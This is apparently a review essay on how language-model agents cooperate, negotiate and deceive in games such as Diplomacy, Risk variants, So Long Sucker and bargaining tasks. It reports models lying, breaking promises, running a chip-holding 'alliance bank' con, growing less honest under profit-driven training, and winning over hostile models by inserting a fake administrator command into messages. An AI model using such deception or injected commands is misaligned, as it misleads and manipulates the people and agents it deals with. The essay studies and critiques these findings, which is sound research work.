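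An agent can get the best group score in the test and still be unable to protect the cooperation that produced it. A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. In one game Germany, the exploiter, captured a home centre from England, which had no units left. England still listed Germany in its written reasoning among the powers "upholding non-aggression pacts". Later that year, Austria noted Germany's aggression but disbanded its own last unit anyway. Mukobi and colleagues describe these agents as "extremely dovish and credulous". They ran only one game for each choice of exploiter, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the transcripts leave little doubt about the weakness.

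GPT-4 was less peaceful under the standard rules. In one game, playing as Austria, it assured Russia that it was leaving Galicia as a demilitarized zone while moving its army from there into Ukraine, on Russia's side of the border, and sending another into Galicia. Across the games, players took centres from each other much more often than in Welfare Diplomacy. The model looked trusting in one game and devious in the other, although its instructions were similar apart from the rules and the goal. A high score in a game that rewards disarmament is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when attacking is to its advantage.

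Talk also seems to matter more in Welfare Diplomacy than in standard Diplomacy. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) had seven copies of a newer model, gemma-4-31B, play four-year games. Nash welfare was higher when the players could exchange meaningful messages than when they were silent or received random ones. When copies of Cicero played standard Diplomacy, replacing real messages with irrelevant ones had made little difference. We would expect this contrast if talk achieves more where interests overlap more, although the difference in agents could also explain it.

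Mohammed and colleagues also made some of the powers communicate through machine translation. Welfare stayed fairly stable, while the numbers of failed orders and clashes between units varied more. In 46 messages, the translation turned "disarmament" into its opposite, and games with more of these errors tended to have more clashes. The errors were almost uncorrelated with welfare, so a group's final score can be similar whether its members coordinate well or badly.

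### From Melting Pot to Concordia: cooperating with strangers

A game among seven copies of a model can't show how the model would treat anyone else. Melting Pot, a 2021 set of tests for agents trained by reinforcement learning, focused on how they behave with unfamiliar partners. Its designers separated the rules of a situation from the other agents in it, so that they could change the agents without changing the rules. The situations took place in simple grid worlds, and Mukobi and colleagues point out that these left little room for communication or long-term planning.

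Concordia, a text-based simulator, made it possible to apply the same idea to language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a contest held with it at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve mutual gains in many environments and with many different partners. The contest had five kinds of situation:

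- merchants haggle over the price of fruit
- friends who prefer different pubs try to end up in the same one
- workers decide whether to join a strike
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- contestants in a reality show play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma

Each agent played in two kinds of scenario. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the agent formed the majority and a minority followed some other strategy. If the minority was uncooperative, the organizers could see whether it broke up the majority's cooperation. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent joined a majority of strangers and had to work out their customs. The organizers wrote the background characters to resemble common human types, such as the naive altruist, the stubborn negotiator and the person who cooperates only if others do.

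The organizers decided beforehand which strategies in each situation were cooperative. An agent's score in a scenario depended on the share of players who cooperated with one another. This avoids comparing one character's happiness with another's, but it makes the result depend on the organizers' judgment of what cooperation looks like. The organizers also included some populations that offered no chance to cooperate, so an agent could lose by agreeing to everything.

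Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Every team had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, so they competed on the code they wrote around it, which could add a memory or do calculations. In 14 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen, the average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent".

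Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the baseline, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. GPT-4 had failed in much the same way in Welfare Diplomacy, where it neither resisted the exploiter nor organized others against it.

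Several teams said their agents scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the final ones. Smith and colleagues suspect that the agents adapted too closely to the practice scenarios. That would be a good reason to test with strangers, because a team that looked only at its practice scores would have thought its agent far more cooperative than it was. But the average of 0.426 is weak evidence about agents in 2026, because Gemma 2 was small even in 2024 and the organizers report that language models sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer.

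### M3-Bench: scoring reasons and messages

These scores would do little to expose an agent that cooperates for nine turns and betrays its partner on the tenth. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to catch such an agent by scoring what it writes as well as what it does. Their benchmark has 24 games, from a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolf, a party game in which some players have secret roles. They tested 11 language models. In each round, a model chooses an action and briefly explains it, and in some versions it also sends a message. Fixed rules score the behaviour, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judges the explanations and messages.

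The behaviour score combines several ideas of cooperativeness. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, it averages six measures. A player's score rises when it cooperates, retaliates when betrayed, forgives, or earns a high payoff. The score falls when the player changes its mind often or defects in the last two rounds. This treats the hard cases sensibly, because an agent that gives in to every demand gets nothing for retaliation, and a late betrayal lowers the score more than it would in a plain average over ten rounds.

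A high score is harder to interpret in other games. One is an auction in which four bidders can secretly agree to keep their bids low. The seller isn't a player, so their collusion hurts only someone outside the game. The behaviour score goes down if the bidders profit from colluding, but goes up the longer their cartel lasts. Another is a simple form of two-player poker, which gives the players nothing to cooperate on. A model's overall score is therefore better understood as a measure of social skill than of cooperativeness.

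Xie and colleagues describe a case in which Kimi-K2-Thinking played the ten-round game against GPT-5.1. The payoffs matched those of Austria and Italy, and both models were told which round was the last. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and then defected. The judge's scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows.

| Rounds | Cooperative behaviour | Self-interest in explanations | Strength of commitments in messages |
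|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 34 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 63 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 94 | 22 |

Kimi's behaviour gave almost no warning, but its explanations became more selfish and its promises weaker well before the last round. This is the best argument for looking beyond results, but it comes from only one game, and the explanations may not reflect what determined the model's choices, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that learned to write friendlier explanations could pass this check without becoming more cooperative.

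The test also can't show whether Kimi defected out of hidden opportunism or because it was following a selfish instruction. The benchmark's standard prompt tells each model to "maximize your own total payoff across all rounds", and defecting always pays more in the last round, so Kimi did what the prompt asked. If a person had given it the goal of a good outcome for both players, it might have cooperated to the end.

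Xie and colleagues also recruited 50 people through a crowdsourcing platform to play all 24 games. In the hardest group of games, people averaged 80.7 for behaviour and 84.7 for communication. GPT-5 pro, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored slightly higher on behaviour (82.2) but much lower on communication (66.8). Its stated reasoning scored 92.0, compared with 77.5 for people. The researchers call this pattern "overthink–undercommunicate" and found it in all three models they classed as reasoning-oriented.

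They also conclude that people are markedly more consistent than models across behaviour, reasoning and communication, but their figures only partly support this. They publish separate results for three of the hardest games, the auction, Werewolf and poker. In these games, the gap between a player's highest and lowest scores for behaviour, reasoning and communication averaged 27 points for GPT-5 pro, about 12 for GPT-5.1, and about 7 for both people and Claude Opus 4.5. People were therefore far more consistent than the reasoning models, but no more consistent than the best of the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge, although Xie and colleagues found no significant sign that it favoured models from its own company.

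### What scores among machines can predict

| Evaluation | Main score | Partners of the agent | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare Diplomacy | Nash welfare of the group, and an exploiter's gain | Copies of itself, sometimes with exploiters | Five Diplomacy players commented on the rules |
| Concordia contest | Share of players who cooperate | Copies of itself, characters written by the organizers and other teams' agents | None in the games |
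| M3-Bench | Behaviour, stated reasoning and communication | Other language models and simple programs | 50 people played the same games, for comparison |

All three omit the partner's gain, although a person choosing a partner would probably care about that score most. Only M3-Bench includes human players, and it uses their scores as a standard for judging the models. People and GPT-5.1 get similar communication scores, but this doesn't show how well they would communicate with each other.

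An agent that fails against other machines is likely to fail against people too. The exploiter in Welfare Diplomacy followed a crude schedule, and its only planned deception was to act peacefully at first. A person who noticed that GPT-4 kept disarming after losing a home centre could do at least as much damage. Likewise, an agent that can't adapt to a stubborn merchant written by the Concordia organizers for a test will probably struggle with a real one. Newer models may have overcome these weaknesses, so the tests would need to be repeated.

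Success with other machines is much harder to carry over to people, as DORA's mediocre results with them showed. Even testing with a different group of machines can change the conclusion, as it did for Cicero's extra messages. Language models may also be unusually easy partners for each other if similar training gave them the same polite habits. People lied to Cicero more often than they lied to each other, and an agent used to polite partners may be badly prepared for that.

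Researchers could measure how cooperative an agent is with people by filling one seat with the agent, a person and a simple program in turn, filling the other seats with people, and comparing how those people do in each case. Welfare Diplomacy would suit this experiment better than the standard game because the players' combined score isn't fixed. But Mukobi and colleagues, who created the game, point out that it has no community of skilled human players, so participants would be hard to find.

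## Deception and winning: whether lying pays for language models

There is a simple argument that an agent can't win a game like Diplomacy honestly. Agreements aren't binding, so a player can promise one thing and do another. Only one player can win, so anyone who wants to win has to turn on their allies eventually. Attacking an ally gains the most ground when the ally doesn't expect it, so a player who wants to win has to deceive the ally into believing the alliance will last. In the earlier example with Austria and Italy, a traitor gains 4 points from the partner's misplaced trust.

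The first two premises are rules of the game. The third is an empirical claim, and it supports the conclusion only if surprise attacks on allies are the main way to get ahead. A player might do just as well by choosing better allies, asking them for more, or moving units more skilfully, which is how Cicero seems to have won most of its games. The argument also leaves out what betrayed players do afterwards. Researchers can test the argument quite directly with language models, by telling a model to deceive and seeing whether it wins more often.

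### A game built around alliances

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) simplifies the board game Risk to make alliances matter more than tactics. Four players compete for 12 territories. Ten of these form four regions, and the other two are chokepoints that control diagonal movement across the board. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. There are only two such pairs, so at least two players must be after the same regions.

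Players can see only the territories they hold or border. Each turn, a player places new troops and may then attack neighbours, with dice deciding the outcome. The player may also open one private negotiation of up to eight messages, but no rule enforces agreements. Finally, the player may place up to two support troops on opponents' territories. Players can't use support troops for themselves, so the only drawback of giving them away is a stronger rival.

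Forty students and faculty members at the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games, each against three language models. The models came from a pool of six, ranging from strong models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to weaker ones such as GPT-4.1 Mini. The players didn't know which models they were facing. The researchers then ran games from the same 82 starting positions with models in all four seats. They call the average over randomly assigned models the "reference agents". They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro separately because it seemed the strongest.

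| | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% or 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of support per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with deception | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

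People won almost twice as often as the reference agents and about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. (Gemini's 44.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of wins in 82 games, so it is either an error or excludes some games.) People also talked to more opponents than the reference agents did and were more willing to attack the players they negotiated with. They promised very little support but received slightly more of it than the models did.

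Some of the paper's claims about people need correcting. It reports that people's negotiations ended in a deal 83.5% of the time in the main results, but 73.5% in the introduction and appendix. By either figure, people walked away far more often than the models, which almost always reached a deal. The abstract calls people "significantly less reliable partners" than language models, but the difference in how often people and the reference agents kept agreements could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly more reliable than people.

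Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest win rate and kept the most agreements, which suggests that breaking promises is not the key to winning. The reference agents were about as reliable as people and won half as often. These comparisons can't settle whether breaking promises helps a player win, because the players also differed in skill, and a strong player may win despite keeping its word.

### Telling agents to deceive

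To change the reference agents' behaviour while keeping their skill the same, O'Neill and colleagues gave them extra instructions and played 162 games under each instruction. The win counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Change | Wins | Win rate | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 53 | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |
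| Bargain harder | 50 | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Seek more support | 50 | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Stay with one partner | 27 | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| No negotiation at all | 20 | 12.3% | – | – |

The last row supports one part of the argument, that an agent needs allies. Agents that couldn't negotiate won about half as often as those that could.

Agents won 17 more games when told to deceive, and 14 more with each of two other instructions, to bargain harder and to seek more support. A difference of three wins in 162 games is far too small to show that deception is the best of the three strategies. The evidence for each gain is also modest, with p-values of 0.017, 0.024 and 0.041. None would pass the simplest correction for testing five changes at once, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01.

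Harder bargaining is a poor example of an honest alternative to deception. Agents told to bargain harder deceived in 30.3% of negotiations, up from 21.1%, and kept almost as few agreements as agents told to deceive. Asking for more apparently led them to promise more than they meant to deliver, or to mislead their partners about what they wanted.

Agents that sought support are a much better example of how a language model can win more without lying more, at least against other language models. They received almost twice as much promised support per deal as before (0.56 instead of 0.29) and promised more in return. They deceived others and kept agreements about as often as before, yet won nearly as often as the agents told to deceive.

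This still doesn't show that an honest agent can win. The support-seekers deceived in more than a fifth of their negotiations, about as often as agents without extra instructions. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test an agent that sought support without deceiving anyone. Such an agent might have kept the whole gain, or the gain might have depended on the deception.

The agent told to stay with a single partner came closest to being loyal. It deceived least and kept the most agreements, but it won only 27 games. Loyalty may have reduced its wins, but so may its instruction to return to the same partner every turn "regardless of circumstances", which kept it from replacing a useless or hostile ally. An honest player can change allies without lying to anyone. The drop from 36 wins to 27 could also be chance (p = 0.10).

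The instruction to deceive has a similar problem. Agents were told to use deception "to convince other players that actions benefiting you are also in their best interests". That calls for more persuasion as well as more lying, so some of the 17 extra wins may have come from true arguments.

O'Neill and colleagues tested these instructions only against other language models, which accepted about 94% of deals. A player that accepts nearly every deal is easy to exploit, whether by lying or by bargaining hard. People rejected more deals and made more counteroffers, so each of the three strategies might gain less against them. We also don't know how much deception contributed to people's own wins, because the researchers measured deception from the models' private reasoning and had nothing comparable for people.

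### Deceiving more and keeping more promises

Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the reference agents, but it also kept more of its agreements. Both can be true because deception and keeping agreements are measured separately. A negotiation counts as deceptive if the agent lied, misled the other player or hid important intentions in bad faith at any point. An agreement counts as kept if the agent later did what it had agreed to do.

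Suppose an agent holds ten negotiations and makes one agreement in each. It lies about another player's plans in three of the negotiations and carries out eight of the ten agreements, so its deception rate is 30% and its follow-through rate is 80%. The lies may even be the reason for the agreements. For example, an agent could invent a threat from Green to get Blue to join an attack, then attack Green as promised.

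One game shows how this can work over a longer period. Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, and formed alliances with both Blue and Green. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue and renewed the alliance to use Blue's support. Yellow attacked Blue on turn 17 and won. An agent could play like this and keep most of its promises until the final turns.

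Gemini 3.1 Pro's high follow-through rate may also be partly due to the kind of promises it made. It promised support in about half of its deals, and support is easy to deliver because the troops have no other use. An agent that mostly promised not to attack its neighbours would be much more tempted to break its word.

The deception figures are less certain than the follow-through figures. To measure follow-through, a language model, GPT-5.2, identified agreements in the conversations, and a program checked them against the players' later actions. GPT-5.2 judged deception itself by reading the messages together with the agent's stated private reasons, which may not reflect what determined the message. Some deception appeared without any instruction to deceive, but the instructions may have encouraged it by calling the negotiation tool "collude" and reminding agents that only one player could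 win.

*PieArena* (2026), which ranks language models on realistic negotiations, also suggests that good results don't require much lying. In its tests, Grok-4 achieved competitive results with a lie rate of about 11%. Several other strong models lied much more, including Gemini 3 Pro (about 40%) and GPT-5.2 (about 34%).

### Broken promises in full-press Diplomacy

General-purpose language models can now play full-press Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* provides software that describes the board to a model in words and collects its messages and orders. In the main tests, the model under study plays France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. France's score adds up how long it survives, how many supply centres it holds and a bonus for winning early.

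The researchers tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises from France's messages, and a second copy compared them with France's next orders. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. These rates depended heavily on what the models had promised.

| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small |
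|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack, or to protect | 18.9% | 49.3% | 34.1% | 28.7% |
| To stay out of a conflict | 10.4% | 29.9% | 25.3% | 23.2% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 78.1% |
| To support another's units | 65.8% | 71.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The researchers suggest that the models understand which promises would most limit their freedom, and break those. A simpler explanation is that a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while keeping a promise to join an attack requires the right order at the right time. The second judge counted failure to act as a broken promise. Many of the models tested with this software ordered their units to hold more than half of the time, and the game engine rejected 6 to 14% of orders as invalid, with support orders especially error-prone. Many of the broken promises in the bottom two rows could therefore be mistakes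 or passivity rather than intentional betrayal.

The top two rows are better evidence of treachery, because an agent usually has to do something to break these promises. Kimi-K2 broke them at a far higher rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference isn't mainly due to the kinds of promises they made. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

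Kimi-K2 gained little visible benefit from its treachery. It scored 40.6 in the main tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Mistral-Small broke about 46% of its promises, going by the rates in the table, but scored only 31.1. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but their results show no sign that breaking promises wins games.

The judges' accuracy is uncertain. The researchers had GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three randomness settings, and its judgments agreed 84% of the time. Agreement was only 0.5 on a standard scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. Both figures measure how consistently GPT-4o agrees with itself, so they are weak evidence of whether people would reach the same verdicts.

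Wongkamjan and colleagues flagged fewer than 1% of Cicero's messages to people as broken commitments, but this figure can't be compared directly with these models' rates, because it is a share of all messages and theirs are shares of promises. Cicero's rate per promise is unknown and could fall within the models' range. The definitions also differ, because the GPT-4o judge counted vague suggestions such as "Let's..." as promises, whereas the program used for Cicero looked for specific moves.

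*Democratizing Diplomacy* also compares approaches in its persuasion test, in which one player must win over six hostile powers. Lying worked markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, but so did a sincere apology. Deception therefore wasn't the only approach that worked, if an apology written on instruction counts as honest. Inserting a fake administrator's command into the message to make the recipient obey succeeded about as often as the best ordinary method and moved opinions more than twice as far. Mistral-Small played all six hostile powers, and the researchers note that other models may respond differently.

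The models could also be gullible. In one game Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew its armies. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, complied fully, but France later invaded anyway. In another game Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, gave Constantinople to Russia, played by OpenAI's o3, in exchange for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself. Russia then moved on to Ankara and eventually eliminated Turkey.

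o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages (p = 0.021) but by only 0.65 points with them (p = 0.79). Other powers remained friendly to o3 even as it grew strong, and the researchers suggest that these relationships may have made it less likely to take territory from its allies. If so, loyalty reduced o3's advantage.

The numbers are too noisy to support this explanation. o3's lead shrank by about 2.5 points, but judging by the p-values, the uncertainty in that change is around 2.7 points, so it could easily be chance. The researchers also didn't track o3's promises, so we don't know whether it was more loyal than Kimi-K2. o3 might have lost its lead because it negotiated less well, or because messages helped Kimi-K2 more.

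### Whether lies that fool models also fool people

These experiments provide little evidence about deceiving people, because language models played every potential victim. A self-published report, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, claims that lies which fooled other models failed on people. The game is So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Four players lay chips on piles and capture them, and anyone who runs out of chips depends on the others for more. The last player left wins, and players need to make alliances and then break them.

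In January 2026, four models played 146 games against each other. Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of the longest games, often with a trick it called the "alliance bank". It offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping, promised to return them later, and then announced that the bank was closed. When four copies of Gemini 3 Flash played each other, the alliance bank never appeared. The report on these games takes this as a sign that Gemini manipulates opponents when it detects weakness, though the 16 games between copies can't rule out other explanations.

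The public then played 605 complete games online, each with one person against three models. People won 535 of them, or 88.4%. Gemini 3 Flash's win rate fell to 3.7%. The report concludes that deception by AI works on other AI systems but not yet on people.

The finding that people won most of the completed games seems solid, but the explanation that they saw through Gemini's alliance bank does not. Gemini mentioned the bank only seven times in the online games, so people had little chance to see through it. The report's own analysis suggests instead that people could wait while the models weakened each other. When a model captured a pile and could eliminate someone's chips, it chose another model's 86% of the time. A random choice would have given 67%, because two of its three opponents were models.

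Gemini did about as well as the average model, so its low win rate isn't evidence that deception backfired, either. The three models together won 11.6% of the games, or about 3.9% per seat. Qwen3 32B did best, at 9.4%, and people rarely attacked it. The report suggests that models get eliminated for drawing attention to themselves.

Another reason for caution is that only about a tenth of the sessions people started led to a completed game. The report argues that losing wasn't why people quit, since nobody had been eliminated in 98% of the abandoned games. But a player can be losing badly before anyone is eliminated, and those who stayed to the end may have been better at the game. The report also treats 605 games as 605 people, although some may have played more than once. Its two phases add up to 751 games, but its stated total is 698. Its count of 1,245 "gaslighting phrases" includes 1,000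 uses of "as promised", which an honest player might also say.

People also beat the reference agents in Cooperate to Compete, but by a much smaller margin, and they did no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models in the So Long Sucker games were mostly smaller or cheaper ones. A test of whether deception works on people would need the same model to play against them with and without an instruction to deceive. O'Neill and colleagues did this with models as opponents.

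### What training to win does to honesty

Even if lying isn't necessary to win, an agent trained only to win might learn to lie because nothing in its training discourages it. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in contests where two agents bid for a client's business. Each agent has a private description of what it can deliver, and the client sees only the agents' claims. One copy of GPT-4o plays the client, and another, which can see the private descriptions, counts false claims.

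Most agents lied without encouragement. When each submitted a single bid, they made at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of sessions, depending on the model. Explicit permission to deceive made false claims more common but hardly changed win rates. In longer contests, where the agents could question each other, permission was associated with a lower win rate in six of seven pairings and no change in the seventh. More lying therefore didn't lead to more wins, at least while the agents' strategies stayed the same.

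That changed when the agents could learn from experience by reviewing a contest afterward and rewriting their own instructions. After one such revision, with deception allowed, the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max rose from 12% to 56%, and the model made more false claims. Ying and colleagues report that deceptive strategies carried over well to new tasks, while honest ones often failed outside the situations where they had developed.

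However, the contest is unusually favourable to liars because the client can't check any claims and never bears the consequences of its choice. An agent that can't do the job therefore has little to lose by saying it can. Qwen may also have learned to write better bids in other ways, so the rise in both figures doesn't show how much of its success came from lying.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied bargaining over a price, where both sides can gain. If a seller would accept as little as $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2, any price in between benefits both, and they have a surplus of $1 to divide. In each round, the buyer and seller exchange messages and make offers at the same time. A language model, GPT-5.2, rates their honesty about their price limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even at their own expense), with 2 for withholding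 information without lying.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues first tested five models without further training. In some games, one side knew both limits while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's. The informed side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, so it usually misled its opponent, but it didn't profit. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides and only the seller was informed, the seller got 29% of the surplus and the buyer 70%. The uninformed side also got the larger share with the other models, the opposite of what game theory predicts. The researchers suggest that the informed side conceded too much in response to its opponent's opening offers.

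They also plot each model's honesty against its average earnings and find that honesty varies while earnings barely do. This is mostly because each model bargained with itself. Whenever the buyer and seller make a deal, their shares add up to the whole surplus, so the model's average is half the surplus however honest it is. The similar earnings are therefore not good evidence that lying makes no difference.

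The training experiment is more informative. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to play one side against an untrained copy of itself. They rewarded it for its share of the surplus and not for lying. As a seller, it raised the price by 35 or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. With one method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average by agreeing. The trained seller's honesty also fell by up to 0.72 points. A trained buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, and its honesty fell by 0.35 points.

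Training for profit thus made the model both richer and less honest, but the dishonesty may not have caused the higher profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues observe that the trained agents' messages remained bland while their offers became more extreme. An untrained opponent that gives in to extreme offers would also lose money to an honest but stubborn seller. The bargaining was also one-off, so a cheated buyer couldn't refuse to deal with the same seller again.

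Dishonesty brought even less benefit when the researchers trained one model to play both sides against itself, rewarding each side for its own share of the surplus. In bargaining where each side knew only its own limit, the trained seller's honesty fell by 0.24 to 0.43 points. The two sides together lost up to 14% of the surplus, depending on the situation, because they made fewer deals.

The evidence for Diplomacy itself is weaker. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the training of a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, on the full-press game. The model earned rewards mainly for gaining supply centres, plus a small bonus for each message, and none for keeping its word. According to a language model's analysis of game summaries, the agent may have increasingly proposed peace just before attacking.

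The researchers tested this by showing volunteers pairs of short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asking which came later. Telling volunteers that the agent became more deceptive should have helped them if that were true, but those given this hint got only 25% right, 23 percentage points lower than without it. A similar hint seemed to help a panel of language models, but the improvement could easily have been chance (p = 0.653). Other changes were much easier to detect. The agent began using grand imperial titles, offered to divide the map into spheres of influence, and sent duplicate messages, each of which earned it the bonus.

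This doesn't show that the agent remained honest, because the excerpts were only about 250 tokens long (fewer than 200 words) and would seldom include both a promise and the attack that broke it. Comparing how many promises the agent broke early and late in training would be a much better test.

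## Credible promises: punishment, reputation and binding agreements

The sellers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained could cheat a buyer without being punished later, because the two never met again. Neighbours in Diplomacy meet every turn, so a player who breaks a promise in spring faces the same neighbour in autumn. If the neighbour can punish betrayal severely enough, even a wholly selfish player will keep its word. Its promise is then credible, meaning the neighbour has reason to believe it whatever the player's character.

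### When keeping a promise pays

In the promise between Austria and Italy, each gets 3 if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now suppose they face this choice every round. Italy keeps its promises until Austria breaks one, and then never cooperates again. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. Let δ (delta) be the weight Austria gives to the next round relative to the current one. It can represent impatience, or the probability that there will be a next round.

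If Austria always keeps its word, it can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If it breaks its word now, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

So Austria keeps its word if it values the next round at least half as much as this one. At δ = 0.8, loyalty is worth 15 and betrayal 9. At δ = 0.4, loyalty is worth 5 and betrayal about 5.7, so Austria attacks.

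Permanent retaliation also hurts Italy, which gets 1 per round instead of 3, so Italy might prefer to forgive after a while. A single round of retaliation isn't enough, because Austria gains 2 now and loses only 2 a round later, when the loss counts for less. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² ≥ 1, so δ must be at least about 0.62. With three rounds the requirement falls to 0.54, so a fairly short memory provides most of the deterrent effect of permanent retaliation.

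Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *CoopEval*. If another round is likely enough, any outcome that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the single-round game can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. But universal betrayal remains an equilibrium. If Austria expects Italy to break every promise, it has no reason to keep its own, however long the game lasts.

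### The last round

Now suppose that both players know the tenth round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after it, so both break their promises. Loyalty in the ninth round therefore can't protect anything in the tenth, so they break their promises there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players don't always reason back that far. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, didn't defect until the last round.

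Cicero's league games had a known final year, but Diplomacy has this problem even without one, because winning ends the game. If taking an ally's centres brings a player to 18, the ally never gets a turn to retaliate. An attack that cripples the ally has nearly the same effect. The gain from betrayal also grows towards the end. If betrayal in the example were worth 20 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 17/19, or about 0.89.

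So in a game with one winner, an alliance can last a long time, but a player who wants to win will eventually reach a turn when punishment no longer deters it. We can't use the formula to work out how often this happens in Diplomacy, because the payoffs change every turn, but simulations give a better idea.

### Contracts between Diplomacy agents

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave agents that played no-press Diplomacy a way to make formal agreements. The agents did not exchange messages in natural language or play against humans. An agreement between two agents restricts the orders that each may give on the next turn, so a program can check exactly whether they kept it.

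The researchers, nearly all at DeepMind, tried two negotiation protocols. Under Mutual Proposal, the only possible contract is peace. Neither side may enter a province the other occupies or a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both sides propose it. To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulates the next turn with and without it and compares its chances of winning.

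Under Propose-Choose, a contract specifies every order the two players will give. Each agent proposes one contract to every other player, then chooses one from all those it has made or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so a greedy proposal will probably fail.

To find plans that a partner might accept, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two players' gains over what each could expect without this deal. That baseline includes what a player could get by dealing with someone else. Suppose one plan raises the players' chances of winning by 4 and 1 percentage points, and another raises both by 2.5. The total gain is the same, but the products are 4 and 6.25, so the agent prefers the balanced plan.

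Kramár and colleagues first tested negotiation with binding contracts. They ran 10,000 games for each mix of negotiating and non-negotiating agents, all of which chose their moves with the same networks. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as non-negotiators under the Propose-Choose protocol and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game.

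Talk had made almost no difference among copies of Cicero. The agents and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but one plausible reason for the contrast is that a player knows exactly what its partner will do from a binding contract, but not from a message.

### Breaking contracts, and punishing those who do

The researchers then allowed agents to break their contracts. A "Simple Deviator" makes agreements like any other negotiator, then chooses its orders as though it had made none. A "Conditional Deviator" assumes its partner will keep the contract, works out its own best response, and breaks the contract if doing so gives it any advantage. Cicero chose its orders in much the same way, though it didn't assume its partner would keep an agreement.

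Against agents that kept every contract, the Simple Deviators won significantly more often than their opponents, and the Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. A "Binary Negotiator" makes no more deals with an agent that has broken a contract with it. A "Sanctioning Agent" also tries to make that agent lose. Instead of maximizing its own chance of winning, V(self), it maximizes

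V(self) − α · V(deviator)

with α set to 1. Suppose that one move would give the Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 25%, while another would give them 17% and 15%. Before the betrayal, the agent would choose the first move. After it, the two moves score −5 and +2, so the agent gives up three points of its own to take ten from the deviator.

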